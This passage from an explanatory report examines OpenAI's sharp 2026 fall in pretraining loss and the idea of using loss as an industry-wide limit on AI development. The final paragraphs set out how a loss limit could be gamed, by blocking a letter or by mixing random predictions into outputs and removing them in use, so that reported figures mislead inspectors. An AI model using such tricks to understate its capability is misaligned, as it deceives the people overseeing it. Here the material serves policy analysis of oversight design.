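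*gw's Shortform*, by the commentator gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use computing power that had become available in the meantime. On this account, the loss fell quickly in 2026 because it had hardly fallen before, so the recent slope is weak evidence about the next few years.

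The averages fit this account fairly well. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the mathematical results of September 2026, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice the rate before 2026 but little more than a quarter of the rate since then. Loss had also dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the years before 2026 show a sharp fall and then a long plateau rather than slow, steady progress.

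The capability indices do not show the same break. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, which loss does not capture. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than it reviews its reports.

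OpenAI's history is consistent with that idea. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, but had almost the same loss. Almost all the progress between the two came from training after pretraining and from reasoning at length. If pretraining then became the main source of progress in 2026, the indices could rise steadily while the loss curve bent sharply. The loss data would still be good evidence that the models of 2026 are better at something no benchmark had tested, but not that overall progress has become seven times as fast.

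### Pretraining loss as a limit

Pachocki also wants to use loss to control the pace of AI development. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would go past a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also notes that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit, and says a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for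 them.

Ivanov's analysis indicates that about 52% of the progress in the best open models (95% interval, 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss, so a limit on loss would leave that share unaffected. The analysis covers 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group.

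A strict limit on loss would therefore slow progress by about half at most, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more money into other methods. Even without a limit, if pretraining loss reached its natural minimum, models could keep improving at about half the present pace for as long as the other methods had room to grow.

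Companies could also game a limit on loss. A company close to the limit has a reason to make its model seem worse than it is, rather than better as on a leaderboard. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable.

A less obvious method would be to mix a model's predictions with random ones. If 10% of the probability went to tokens chosen at random, the measured loss would rise by up to 0.105 (−ln 0.9), or about 70% of the difference between GPT-4 and the model with the mathematical results. The company could remove the noise whenever it used the model. An inspector who saw only the reported figures would not notice, so enforcing a limit would require access to the model itself. Otherwise, the loss curve could flatten just below the limit while the models continued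 to improve.
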